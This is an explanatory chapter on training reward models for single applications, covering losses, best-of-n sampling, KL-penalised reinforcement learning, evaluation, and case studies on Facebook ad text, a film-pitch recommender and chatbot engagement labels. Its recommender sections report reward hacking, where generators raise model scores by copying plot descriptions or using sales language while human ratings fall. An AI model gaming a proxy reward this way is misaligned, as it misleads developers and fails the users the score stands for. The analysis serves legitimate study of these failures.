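# Reward models for a single application: training a model to score a language model's responses

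## What a reward model for one application is and how it is fitted

A reward model is trained to take a context and a response and return a number for how well the response meets a chosen objective. A second model, the generator, produces the response. The generator is usually a large language model, and papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy. Developers of general-purpose assistants use reward models to make the generator helpful and harmless across many kinds of requests. A company that uses a language model for one application can train a reward model for a narrower objective, such as clicks on an advertisement or people's willingness to keep talking to a fictional character.

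A good response in one setting may be a poor one in another. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks for the most valuable films. At a film seminar, that person probably wants analysis of the acting and cinematography, while at a business event they probably want to know the films' commercial value. A general reward model has to rank the possible answers the same way in both settings unless the context shows which setting it is.

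### The parts in one application

Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their copy. A bookshop might enter "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." and choose from several variations. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the language model behind this tool to write text that draws more clicks. The context is the advertiser's original text, and the response is a variation of it. The generator is a version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

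The labels, which the reward model learns to predict, came from tests that advertisers had already run. Many advertisers had tried several hand-written texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same, and Meta had the click-through rate (clicks divided by views) of each text. Jiang and colleagues turned these records into about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the preferred one. They kept only texts with at least 2,000 views, so each label reflects the behaviour of thousands of people rather than the handful of opinions an annotation team would supply.

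Clicks are a proxy here, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. Advertisers want sales, but so few views end in a purchase that Jiang and colleagues found the purchase rate too noisy to use.

A reward model fitted to these pairs can score text that no Facebook user has seen. This is useful during training, because the generator produces many texts that nobody will publish, and collecting live clicks takes time and an audience.

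### From language model to score

The usual starting point is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. Its final layer, the head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers remove that head and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. The two small reward models in *CRISP* (2026), a study of cultural propriety, compute the score as

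$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

where $x$ is the context, $y$ the response and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token, while $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are parameters of the new layer. The formula uses the last token because a network that works from left to right has the whole context and response behind it only there. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets it out, both training and use discard the outputs at all earlier tokens.

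*CRISP* trains the new layer and the whole network beneath it. Freezing the language model takes less compute. *OR Else* (2026) does this with a Llama model of a billion parameters, training only a small head of about one million parameters on top. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models and notes that larger ones generally do better on new data. For a single application, a small base model may be enough to start from. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for example, uses base models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

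Reward models are most commonly trained for one pass through the data, because further passes tend to make the model memorise its pairs, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules on a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got its best results from a single pass, though *CRISP* used two.

A company with few labels of its own can train on general ones first. Cheng and colleagues fit a reward model to fewer than 200,000 general preference pairs, then continue training it on pairs from the target field. To test this, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four fields, including business and entertainment, and counted the target field's answer as better than the others. Because these preferences are simulated, the study is better evidence about training schedules than about what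 people in those fields like. They found that using a wider set of general pairs and also training the model to reproduce the preferred responses word by word helped the specialised model keep its general judgement.

A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general language model to judge responses. This prompted judge receives written instructions, the context and one or two responses, and writes its assessment as text. The instructions Lambert reprints from an early benchmark tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the two answers, explain its verdict briefly, and end with A, B or a tie. A prompted judge needs no labels, and the developer can change its criteria by editing a sentence in the instructions.

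A prompted judge's weakness for a single application is that it has no record of outcomes. For example, it cannot learn from an instruction which of two bookshop advertisements Facebook users clicked more. Lambert also reports that prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on the benchmarks for the task, though this may change as general models improve. Many developers now combine the two approaches by using a prompted judge to produce the preference labels for training a reward model.

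### Three losses for three forms of label

Fitting a reward model requires a loss, a number that increases when the scores match the labels less well. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. The form of the loss depends on the kind of label.

Where the label says which of two responses is better, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network puts out numbers of either sign, so one writes $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

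$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is the sigmoid of that gap, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

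$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the bookshop text that drew more clicks and 0.4 to the other. The gap is 0.8, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.449, so the predicted probability that the first text wins is $1/1.449$, or about 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If the second text had drawn more clicks, the model would have given the actual result a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be about 1.17. Two equal scores give a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693, whichever text won, so a model whose loss stays near 0.693 during training has not learned to predict which text wins.

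Training pushes a pair's two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gives to the labeled winner. This is 0.31 for the pair above, and close to zero when the winner already scores much higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as an automatic concentration on hard examples. The push is strongest for pairs that the model firmly ranks the wrong way, and in click data some of those pairs are mislabeled.

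Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The added amount can differ between contexts, because the two responses in a pair always share the same context. Pair data therefore don't set a common scale across prompts. If a reply to one user scores 2 and a reply to another user scores 1, the first reply is not necessarily better. Some teams choose a zero point by convention. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023), who built a film recommender at Google, subtract the mean so that scores average zero. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports score differences separately for each configuration and uses one shared reward model whenever it compares generators.

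Many products record no pairs at all. They record whether something happened after a response: a thumbs-up, a heart, another message. The usual loss for such events is binary cross-entropy. With $s=1$ if the event occurred and $s=0$ if it did not,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big].$$

A reward model fitted in this way, to predict the probability of one user behaviour, is called a user signal model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes several trained for Meta's character chatbots, including one that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that a single score replaces the gap between two scores, so a score of zero now means an even chance. A score of 0.8 means a predicted probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37 if the behaviour occurs and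 1.17 if it does not. Scores from different contexts can be compared as probabilities, although a high score may reflect the context more than the response. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that heart reactions in Meta's assistant cluster in certain kinds of conversation and often come with a goodbye.

Reward models for numerical ratings are usually fitted with squared error, $\mathcal{L} = (s - r(x,y))^2$, where $s$ is the rating and $r(x,y)$ is the model's score. A response with a rating of 4 and a score of 3.2 has a loss of 0.64. The fitted scores are on the same scale as the ratings. Jeong and colleagues use both losses in one application: Bradley-Terry for pairs compared on how appealing a recommendation is, and squared error for a numerical similarity score that measures how closely the recommendation relates to the user's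 tastes.

Ratings can also become pairs. Lambert describes a simple method that matches the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Annotators often mark how much better one response is on a scale of five or eight points, but most developers then keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team kept the strength of the preference by subtracting a margin from the gap inside the sigmoid. With a margin of 3, the pair worked out above would have a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, and training would keep widening the gap. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because the benefit had shrunk.

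The choice of loss can matter a good deal. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a reward model directly to click-through rates, one text at a time, and it was worse at ordering similar texts than the one fitted to pairs. This is probably because the click-through rate depends heavily on the image, the audience and the kind of business, which are the same for both texts in a pair and so don't affect the comparison.

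Although Bradley-Terry labels compare pairs of responses, the fitted model is normally pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time. A pairwise model takes both responses together and predicts which is better. Nie and colleagues trained one model of each kind from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the pairwise model, they randomly placed the better response first or second so that its position did not reveal the label.

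The Bradley-Terry model makes crude assumptions about preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it does not allow ties or circular preferences, and it reduces every quality of a response to one number. Longer responses also tend to get higher scores unless developers correct for length. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, adds that people's preferences change while they are labelling and depend on how the question is framed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, defends the model because it yields a simple loss, but cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

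### What a finished reward model is used for

The least intrusive use of a reward model is to compare candidate generators before release. A team runs the old and new generators on the same prompts and scores both sets of responses. Han and colleagues compare average scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Nie and colleagues compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which the new generator's response scores higher. A Bradley-Terry model is enough for comparing averages. Its training on pairs leaves an arbitrary amount in the scores for each prompt, but that amount cancels out as long as both generators answer the same prompts.

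Best-of-n sampling puts the reward model to work on individual responses. The generator writes $n$ responses to one context and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} r(x,y_i).$$

The generator does not change. Each response delivered requires $n$ generations, and the gains shrink as $n$ grows. The best of four is on average at the 80th percentile of what the generator would write for that context, and the best of nine is at the 90th.

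The same selection can produce training data. Nie and colleagues have a candidate model write $k$ responses to a message from real traffic, score them with the reward model, and add the top one to the training set if its score is above a threshold. Fine-tuning then teaches the generator to imitate the selected responses. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls this rejection sampling and presents it as the natural step before full reinforcement learning. If the reward model was trained on pairs, the threshold is harder to justify than the choice of the top response, because a fixed threshold compares scores across contexts, while the labels only compared responses within the same context.

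Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the generator in direct response to the scores. The generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, over many thousands of rounds. Left to itself this process can carry the generator a long way from ordinary language, so developers add a KL penalty, a cost that keeps the generator's output distribution close to that of the model it started from. The objective is

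$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $D$ the set of prompts. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the generator now writes a response ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that response must score 0.23 higher to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the starting model. The penalty slows over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising after real quality has stopped improving, but does not rule it out. Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length, because their generator tended to write advertisements that were too long.

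### How developers check one

The basic check for a model fitted to pairs is held-out pairwise accuracy. The developers set some pairs aside before training, then count how often the fitted model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pairs need to be held out because accuracy on training pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The reward model in *OR Else*, for example, ranks 60 to 61% of its pairs correctly, but it was trained on those pairs.

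Even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice, because people's choices vary. If people choose one response over another with probability 0.69, no model can predict their choice more than 69% of the time. The advertising reward model predicted about 57% of held-out pairs correctly. The generator trained on its scores still raised advertisers' click-through rate by 6.7% over a generator that had only imitated curated advertisements. A reward model only slightly better than chance can apparently be useful when training applies it to enough text.

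Accuracy depends only on which of two responses the model scores higher. A calibration check tests whether the model's probabilities are right. Among pairs where the model gives one response a 0.69 probability of being preferred, that response should be the preferred one about 69% of the time.

With ratings, the natural measure is the correlation between scores and human ratings on held-out responses. It runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. Developers can also compute a correlation across generators, between their average scores and users' reactions. Han and colleagues did this for ten successive versions of Meta's assistant, using the change in heart reactions when users were given each version, and found a correlation of 0.95. This strongly supports using the scores to screen versions before release. But it rests on ten points, and none of the ten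 versions had been trained directly on the heart-reaction score, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts users' reactions once a generator is trained to raise it.

An A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares what they do, gives stronger evidence. The test of the advertising generator randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States and ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the difference in clicks to the generator rather than to some difference between the groups. But clicks are only a proxy for sales, so a test that measures only clicks can mislead when the two diverge.

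### Where the method came from

Researchers developed the present method between 2017 and 2022. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which Cheng and colleagues cite as one source of the pairwise loss. In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a research programme for getting AI systems to pursue what their users intend. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the team had to weight the pairs so that the reward model did not overfit to individual prompts. Lambert traces the method's intellectual roots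 further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Most of that work relied on people hired to compare responses. Companies with a product in use can use other records. The seven applications below differ most in the labels they start from.

| Application | What the reward model scores | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendations | A text that recommends a film to a user | Film ratings, item descriptions and comparisons of texts |
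| Chatbot replies | A reply in a conversation | What the user does next |
| Assistant replies | A reply from a general assistant | Heart reactions |
| Character chat | A reply in the voice of a character | Annotators' choices between replies, and user behaviour such as continuing |
| Advertisements and product lists | An advertising text or a list of products | Clicks and sales |
| Feedback on fiction | Comments on a piece of fiction | Human ratings |
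| Responses for individual users | A response to a particular user | Preferences attributed to that user |

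## Movie recommendations scored from ratings and item descriptions

In October 2023, Jeong and colleagues described a film recommender that writes short texts, which they call pitches, telling a user why a particular film might suit them. The study assumes the film has already been chosen and deals only with writing the pitch. The pitches were hard to score because the data set, MovieLens, contains people's ratings of films but no ratings of texts about films. The team therefore made labels from the film ratings and from film descriptions written by a language model. They published their prompts, loss functions and weights, so readers can check what a reward model could learn from each label.

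### Turning ratings into vectors

The team used a version of MovieLens in which 162,541 users rated 62,423 films. A table with a row for every film and a column for every user would have about ten billion cells, and the 25 million ratings fill roughly one in 400. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing ratings from patterns in the existing ones. If two people have agreed about many films, each will probably like a film that the other loved.

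The usual method learns a list of numbers, an embedding, for each user and each film. With $\mathbf{u}$ for the user's embedding and $\mathbf{i}$ for the film's, the predicted rating is their dot product:

$$\hat{r} = \mathbf{i}\cdot\mathbf{u}.$$

To predict a rating, the model multiplies the user's embedding and the film's embedding entry by entry and adds up the results. For a user with the embedding (1.5, 0.5), the predicted rating is 3.5 for a film at (2, 1) and 2.25 for a film at (0.5, 3). Training adjusts the embeddings until the predicted ratings are close to the known ones. Real embeddings have many more entries, and nobody chooses in advance what each entry represents, though one may turn out to track something like how violent a film is.

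A language model can't use these numbers directly. Jeong and colleagues added adapters, small three-layer networks that convert an embedding into the kind of vector the model uses for words. They trained the adapters on tasks such as writing out a film's plot from its embedding. They trained only the adapters first and then the whole network, because training everything at once gave worse results. The finished generator receives the film's description as text, but it receives information about the user only as an embedding.

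### Four scores for one pitch

The team wanted a pitch to be accurate, convincing, suited to the user and focused on what the user cares about. It built a separate score for each aim.

| Score | What the model reads | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Pitch and film description | Entailment judgements from existing data sets | None of its own: an existing classifier |
| Appeal | Pitch and film description | The more convincing of two pitches, as a language model judged them | Bradley-Terry |
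| Personalisation | Pitch, film embedding and user embedding | The pitch, assumed to beat the plain description | Bradley-Terry |
| Preference relevance | Pitch, film description and user embedding | Average similarity between the pitch and a written profile of the user's tastes | Squared error |

The precision score measures whether the film's description supports the pitch. A classifier takes both texts and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the description entails the pitch, meaning that a reader who accepts the description would conclude that the pitch is true. Older measures of summaries count shared words, so a false sentence can score well if it reuses the right words. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can also score well on entailment by copying the description or writing something uninformative.

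The score also depends on the description being accurate. PaLM2-L, a large Google language model, wrote the descriptions from what it had learned about the films. Its plot of *Terminator 2* says that humans send a soldier back in time to protect the young John Connor, but that soldier is from the first film. In the second, a reprogrammed machine protects John. A generator trained without the reward models got this right in its pitch, while the one trained on the combined reward named the soldier, Kyle Reese, as John's protector. The faulty description supports this wrong claim more than the correct one.

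For appeal, PaLM2-L wrote pitches in answer to an instruction to convince someone to watch the film. It then read two pitches for the same film, explained which was more convincing and named the winner. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these verdicts. With $Y_w$ for the winning pitch, $Y_l$ for the losing one and $A$ for the appeal score, the probability is

$$P(Y_w \succ Y_l) = \frac{e^{A(Y_w)}}{e^{A(Y_w)}+e^{A(Y_l)}}.$$

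The paper has the losing pitch's score in the numerator, which would make a pitch less likely to win as its score rose. This looks like a misprint, since the loss function that follows is correct.

Preference relevance is meant to catch a pitch that dwells on features that don't interest the user. PaLM2-L received up to five films the user had rated 4 or higher and up to five rated lower, and described a viewer with those tastes in ten bullet points. A film with three stars out of five therefore counts as disliked. An encoder then turned each bullet point, the film description and the pitch into vectors. The team used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, to find the bullet points closest to the film, and then averaged the pitch's similarity to the user's preferences. A reward model learned to predict this average from the pitch, the film description and the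 user's embedding.

This kind of similarity mostly reflects whether two texts share a subject. One profile in the paper includes a dislike of sentimental films, and a pitch that praises a film's sentiment might score as similar to that line.

### What the personalisation label can teach

Jeong and colleagues say personalisation is perhaps the most important criterion for such a recommender. They considered training a model to predict the user's estimated rating from the pitch, but decided this assumed too much about what a text alone can reveal. Instead, they assumed that a pitch written for a user is more personalised than the plain description of the film, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to pairs of pitches and descriptions. The reward model takes the user's embedding as an input, but its training data included no user judgments of the texts.

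A pitch differs from a description in many ways besides its fit to a user. It addresses the reader as "you", praises the film and urges the reader to watch it, while a description recounts the plot and often lists criticisms. A reward model could therefore distinguish the two without using the user's embedding.

The Bradley-Terry loss would teach the model little more, because the gradient on the scores shrinks toward zero as the winner pulls ahead. If sales language alone puts the pitch 5 points ahead of the description, the gradient is less than 1% of its maximum. The model could reach a very low loss before learning anything about taste.

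The appendix describes a second way to make pairs. PaLM2-L rewrote an existing pitch to suit a user's profile, and the rewritten pitch counted as more personalised than the original. Both texts in these pairs are pitches, so a reward model can't pick the preferred one just by recognising which text is a pitch. But the prompt told PaLM2-L to "immensely improve" the pitch and make it more convincing, so the preferred text should also be more persuasive. PaLM2-L also compared rewritten pitches with one another, using a prompt to choose the more "customized and convincing" one. The personalisation labels therefore partly reflect how appealing a pitch is.

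A cleaner test would take two pitches for the same film, written in the same way for two different users, and check whether the reward model scores the first user's pitch higher for that user. A reward model that ignored the user's embedding would be right about half the time. Jeong and colleagues report no such test, but they print three pairs of pitches to illustrate what the scores capture. In all three, the pitch from the generator trained on the combined reward opens by addressing the reader with "If you", and the other opens with a statement about the film. The texts do mention tastes from the user's profile, so the score may well detect some real tailoring, but these examples don't show whether it does or only detects the form of address.

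### The combined reward and its results

The reward for a finished pitch is a weighted sum of the four scores:

$$r = 2.0\,\text{precision} + 0.1\,\text{appeal} + 1.0\,\text{personalisation} + 1.0\,\text{relevance}.$$

The team chose the weights by grid search (trying many combinations) and added a KL penalty. The weights alone don't show how much each score matters, because the scores have different ranges. Precision can't exceed 1, while the personalisation scores in the study run from about −12 to −1.

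The reported averages give a rough idea of each score's influence. The generator trained on the combined reward scored 0.17 higher on precision, 4.28 higher on appeal and 6.34 higher on personalisation than the version trained only to imitate sample pitches. Multiplied by their weights, these gains are 0.34, 0.43 and 6.34. If the team trained on the same scales that it reports, most of the increase in reward came from personalisation, the score with the most doubtful label.

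The main test used 200 held-out pairs of a user and a film. P4LM, the generator trained on the combined reward, reached a precision of 0.71, against 0.54 for the imitation-trained version and 0.57 for the much larger PaLM2-L with a detailed prompt. Its personalisation score was −5.94, against −12.28 and −8.70 for those two models, and its appeal score was 3.45, against −0.83 and −1.84. Its preference relevance was lower, at 90.94 against about 93 for the other two. A smaller version of P4LM scored higher than the full one on appeal and slightly higher on personalisation, but lower on precision.

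These numbers come from the same reward models used to train the generator, so training raised the scores but may not have improved the pitches. Jeong and colleagues also report that appeal rose by about 300%, but that percentage has no clear meaning because the zero point of the appeal score is arbitrary.

The sample pitches suggest that precision rose through copying from the item descriptions. P4LM's pitch for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* repeats the description's plot almost word for word, including the ending. The classifier would likely score such a pitch as accurate, but few people would want a recommendation that gives away the ending.

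### What human raters made of the pitches

The study's most informative experiment trained four more generators, each on only one of the four scores. The reward models then scored these generators' outputs, and people rated the same outputs from 1 to 5.

| Trained only on | Precision: model / human | Personalisation: model / human | Appeal: model / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 / 4.18 | −11.23 / 3.92 | −0.64 / 4.36 |
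| Personalisation | 0.47 / 4.33 | −0.77 / 3.96 | 8.62 / 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 / 4.53 | −6.40 / 3.94 | 6.05 / 4.43 |
| Preference relevance | 0.50 / 4.44 | −10.61 / 3.93 | 0.72 / 4.39 |

Training on entailment alone gave the highest precision according to the classifier but the lowest according to people. Training on personalisation alone gave the highest appeal score but the lowest human rating for appeal. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the generators were reward hacking, meaning they got high scores without achieving what the scores were meant to measure. They recommend combining several reward models so that each limits how far a generator can exploit the others.

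The two reversals are probably not due to chance. The paper reports margins of 0.05 to 0.07 for the human averages without defining them. They are too small to be the spread of individual ratings, so they are probably standard errors, which estimate how far an average would typically move with a new sample of ratings. If so, the lowest and highest human precision ratings are about five standard errors apart, and the lowest appeal rating is more than three standard errors below the next one. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the true margins may be wider, but probably not by enough to explain gaps this large.

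The human ratings for personalisation differ by at most 0.04, about half a standard error, although the reward model's scores range from −11.23 to −0.77. But the ratings fall in exactly the order that the reward model predicts, which would happen by chance one time in 24. So the score may detect something real, but training hard on it made almost no difference that people could see.

The claim of reward hacking is also broader than the table supports. The generators trained on appeal and on personalisation each received the highest human rating for the quality they were trained on, though by margins within the noise. Only the generator trained solely on precision received the lowest human rating for its target quality.

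Even that result may reflect the raters more than the classifier. The team hired 100 people, showed them a plot, a profile of the viewer and a pitch, and asked how far they agreed that all the information in the pitch was grounded in the plot. The classifier measures something close to this, so pitches that copy the plot should do well on both. But checking every claim against a long plot is tedious, and raters may give a fluent pitch the benefit of the doubt. The sample form also had a faulty plot, which described *The Empire Strikes Back* and then continued into the events of the next film.

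Separate evidence suggests that people are poor at this task. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people read explanations of film recommendations alongside three films from the user's viewing history. They gave the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations from a prompt that contained no viewing history and no information on how the recommender had chosen the film, so the language model had invented the user's preferences. One-sentence explanations based on the recommender's actual reason got the lowest rating, 3.12. Longer explanations also tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46.

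The appeal reversal is better evidence of reward hacking, because raters can judge for themselves whether a pitch sounds fluent and convincing. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the personalisation-trained generator may have scored high on appeal because well-tailored text could be inherently appealing, but the human rating of 4.05 counts against that. A likelier explanation is that both reward models learned to give high scores to the same sales language, which their training prompts encouraged, and that the generator produced more of it than people liked.

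Personalisation is even harder to judge, because the raters had to assess someone else's taste from a profile that PaLM2-L had guessed from a handful of films. The viewer who had rated the films never saw the pitch. The profile on the sample form described the viewer as a Spielberg fan partly on the basis of *JFK*, which Oliver Stone directed. Other profiles list a liking for well-made films with a strong story, which would fit almost any favourable pitch. Wardatzky and colleagues found that their participants barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.11 for every type of explanation. The flat personalisation ratings could therefore mean that all four generators tailored their pitches equally well, or that the raters could not tell the difference.

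P4LM received no human ratings, so the paper's main remedy, combining several rewards, is untested on people. The model scores offer some indirect support, because P4LM's scores were less extreme than those of each single-reward generator on the reward it was trained on. This would be expected if each reward limits the effect of the others.

### How later reward designs differ

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) presented the next version of the work at a conference on language modelling. It describes a joint reward for factual consistency, convincingness and personalisation, and its abstract does not mention preference relevance as a separate part of the reward. Other groups have since checked facts and users' tastes in more detail and looked for rewards that depend less on text generated by a language model.

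To assess factual accuracy, researchers have moved towards checking individual statements. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six systems that explain recommendations, using five categories of Amazon reviews. The explanations scored 0.81 to 0.90 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to a reference text. But when the researchers used a language model to check the individual statements, they found support for only 4% to 33% of them. A score based on similarity, such as preference relevance, can evidently be high even when a text is mostly unsupported. These are evaluation measures, but a reward model could use the same approach to give partial credit for each supported claim.

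*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) finds that explanations can be true of the item and still cite features the user does not care about, which is the problem preference relevance was meant to address. The paper treats consistency with the user's interests as a separate objective. *Curr-RLCER* (2026) uses a sentiment classifier to infer a rating from the explanation, and rewards agreement between that rating and the one the system predicts. A pitch that oversells a film with a low predicted rating would therefore lose reward. Jeong's four scores do not account for how much the user is likely to enjoy the film.

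Some developers write simpler rules. The reward in *Shielded RecRL* (2026) combines a KL penalty with scores for the explanation's length, relevant keywords and complete sentences. The method also keeps explanation training from damaging the item ranking. Its click-through rate was 1.225 times that of the baseline on a data set of Amazon books, though this is weaker evidence than a live test. Such rules are easy to inspect, but a generator can satisfy them by inserting the right words.

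Language models still supply many of the labels. *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025) uses a language model in place of people to judge explanations. Its training replaces fixed weights with Pareto optimisation, which looks for solutions where no objective can improve without making another worse. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) infers a reward that would explain a language model's own recommendations. A language model also generated the endorsements and reasons for purchase in Google Research's *REGEN*, a later data set for training conversational recommenders.

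Such labels may be unreliable. Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate explanations and found low agreement among them, although the models ranked the types of explanation in moderately similar orders. The models' ratings of the recommended film also changed with the explanation. One model's average rating for whether the film was good and fitted the user's taste ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the types of explanation, even though the films and viewing histories were the same. Labels from such a judge would train a reward model to score a film as a better match when its explanation is better written.

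### Using the recommender's own predictions as the reward

Another approach takes the reward from the recommender, which has at least been trained on what people did. *Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) connects a language model and a recommender in a closed loop and uses the recommender's results to train the language model. More directly, the rating predicted by collaborative filtering can serve as the reward when a language model names the next item for a user.

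Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* that this kind of reward can narrow the range of products a model recommends. They trained a small language model on Amazon purchases of beauty products, then rewarded it with the scores of a fixed collaborative-filtering model. Across 15,750 test users, the number of different products the language model ranked first fell from 1,317 before this second stage to 837 after it. For sports products, the number fell from 840 to 169. Accuracy on beauty products hardly changed by a standard measure, with the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the top ten going from 8.51% to 8.43%. The collaborative-filtering model was less narrow itself, putting 3,407 different products first when it ranked the beauty catalogue directly.

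To find the cause, Li and colleagues split the score for user $u$ and item $i$ into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i).$$

Here $m(i)$ is the item's average score across many users, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far this user's score departs from that average. For example, a popular shampoo might score 5.0 for one user and 4.8 on average, while a niche one scores 4.0 and 2.5. The popular shampoo has the higher full score, but the niche one has the higher $\varepsilon(u,i)$, 1.5 to 0.2. When trained on $m(i)$ alone, the model ranked only 32 different beauty products first, compared with 1,830 when trained on $\varepsilon(u,i)$ alone. A KL penalty ten times as strong made almost no difference.

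The correction lowered accuracy for the beauty products, where the share of users with a hit fell to 8.13%. A simple rule reached 8.76% and still put 1,659 different products first. It rewards the model for naming the item the user chose next and applies a penalty that depends on rank. Li and colleagues note that two earlier projects, MiniOneRec and ReRe, tried collaborative-filtering rewards, saw accuracy decline and settled on similar rules.

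The same subtraction would be a useful check on Jeong's personalisation score. One could score a pitch for its intended user, then subtract its average score across other users. Praise and sales language should raise the score for everyone and so cancel out, leaving whatever the reward model has learned about the intended user.

None of these offline checks shows that users are better served. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) argues that recommenders have no clear ground truth for satisfaction, because the evidence is late, noisy and sparse, and that developers have to validate a reward design in live use. A company with enough users can train on their reactions directly. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a reward model with training on real user feedback in live A/B tests of a video recommender. In one set of results, the reward model raised watch time by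 0.537% and user feedback raised it by 0.610%. The report calls the reward model susceptible to reward hacking, but the gap was small, and mixing the two sources raised watch time by only 0.118%.

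## Chatbot replies scored by what users do next

A chatbot's developer can learn how users react to a reply from what they do next, much as a video service can learn from how long people watch. A user may answer, ask for another version, complain, say thanks or leave. Researchers call a label inferred from such behaviour a pseudo-label because it stands in for a judgement the user may never have given.

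### What Chai Research counted as a good reply

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. By March 2023 it had millions of daily users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on what those users did. The chatbots' replies came from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland.

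The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. The team tried three kinds of label. Under the continuation label, a reply gets 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages, and 0 otherwise. With $K=1$, only the last reply in a conversation gets 0. Under the retry label, a reply gets 0 if the user pressed the app's button to have the chatbot write it again, and 1 otherwise. The third label uses star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies, and a reply gets 1 if it received at least a chosen number of stars.

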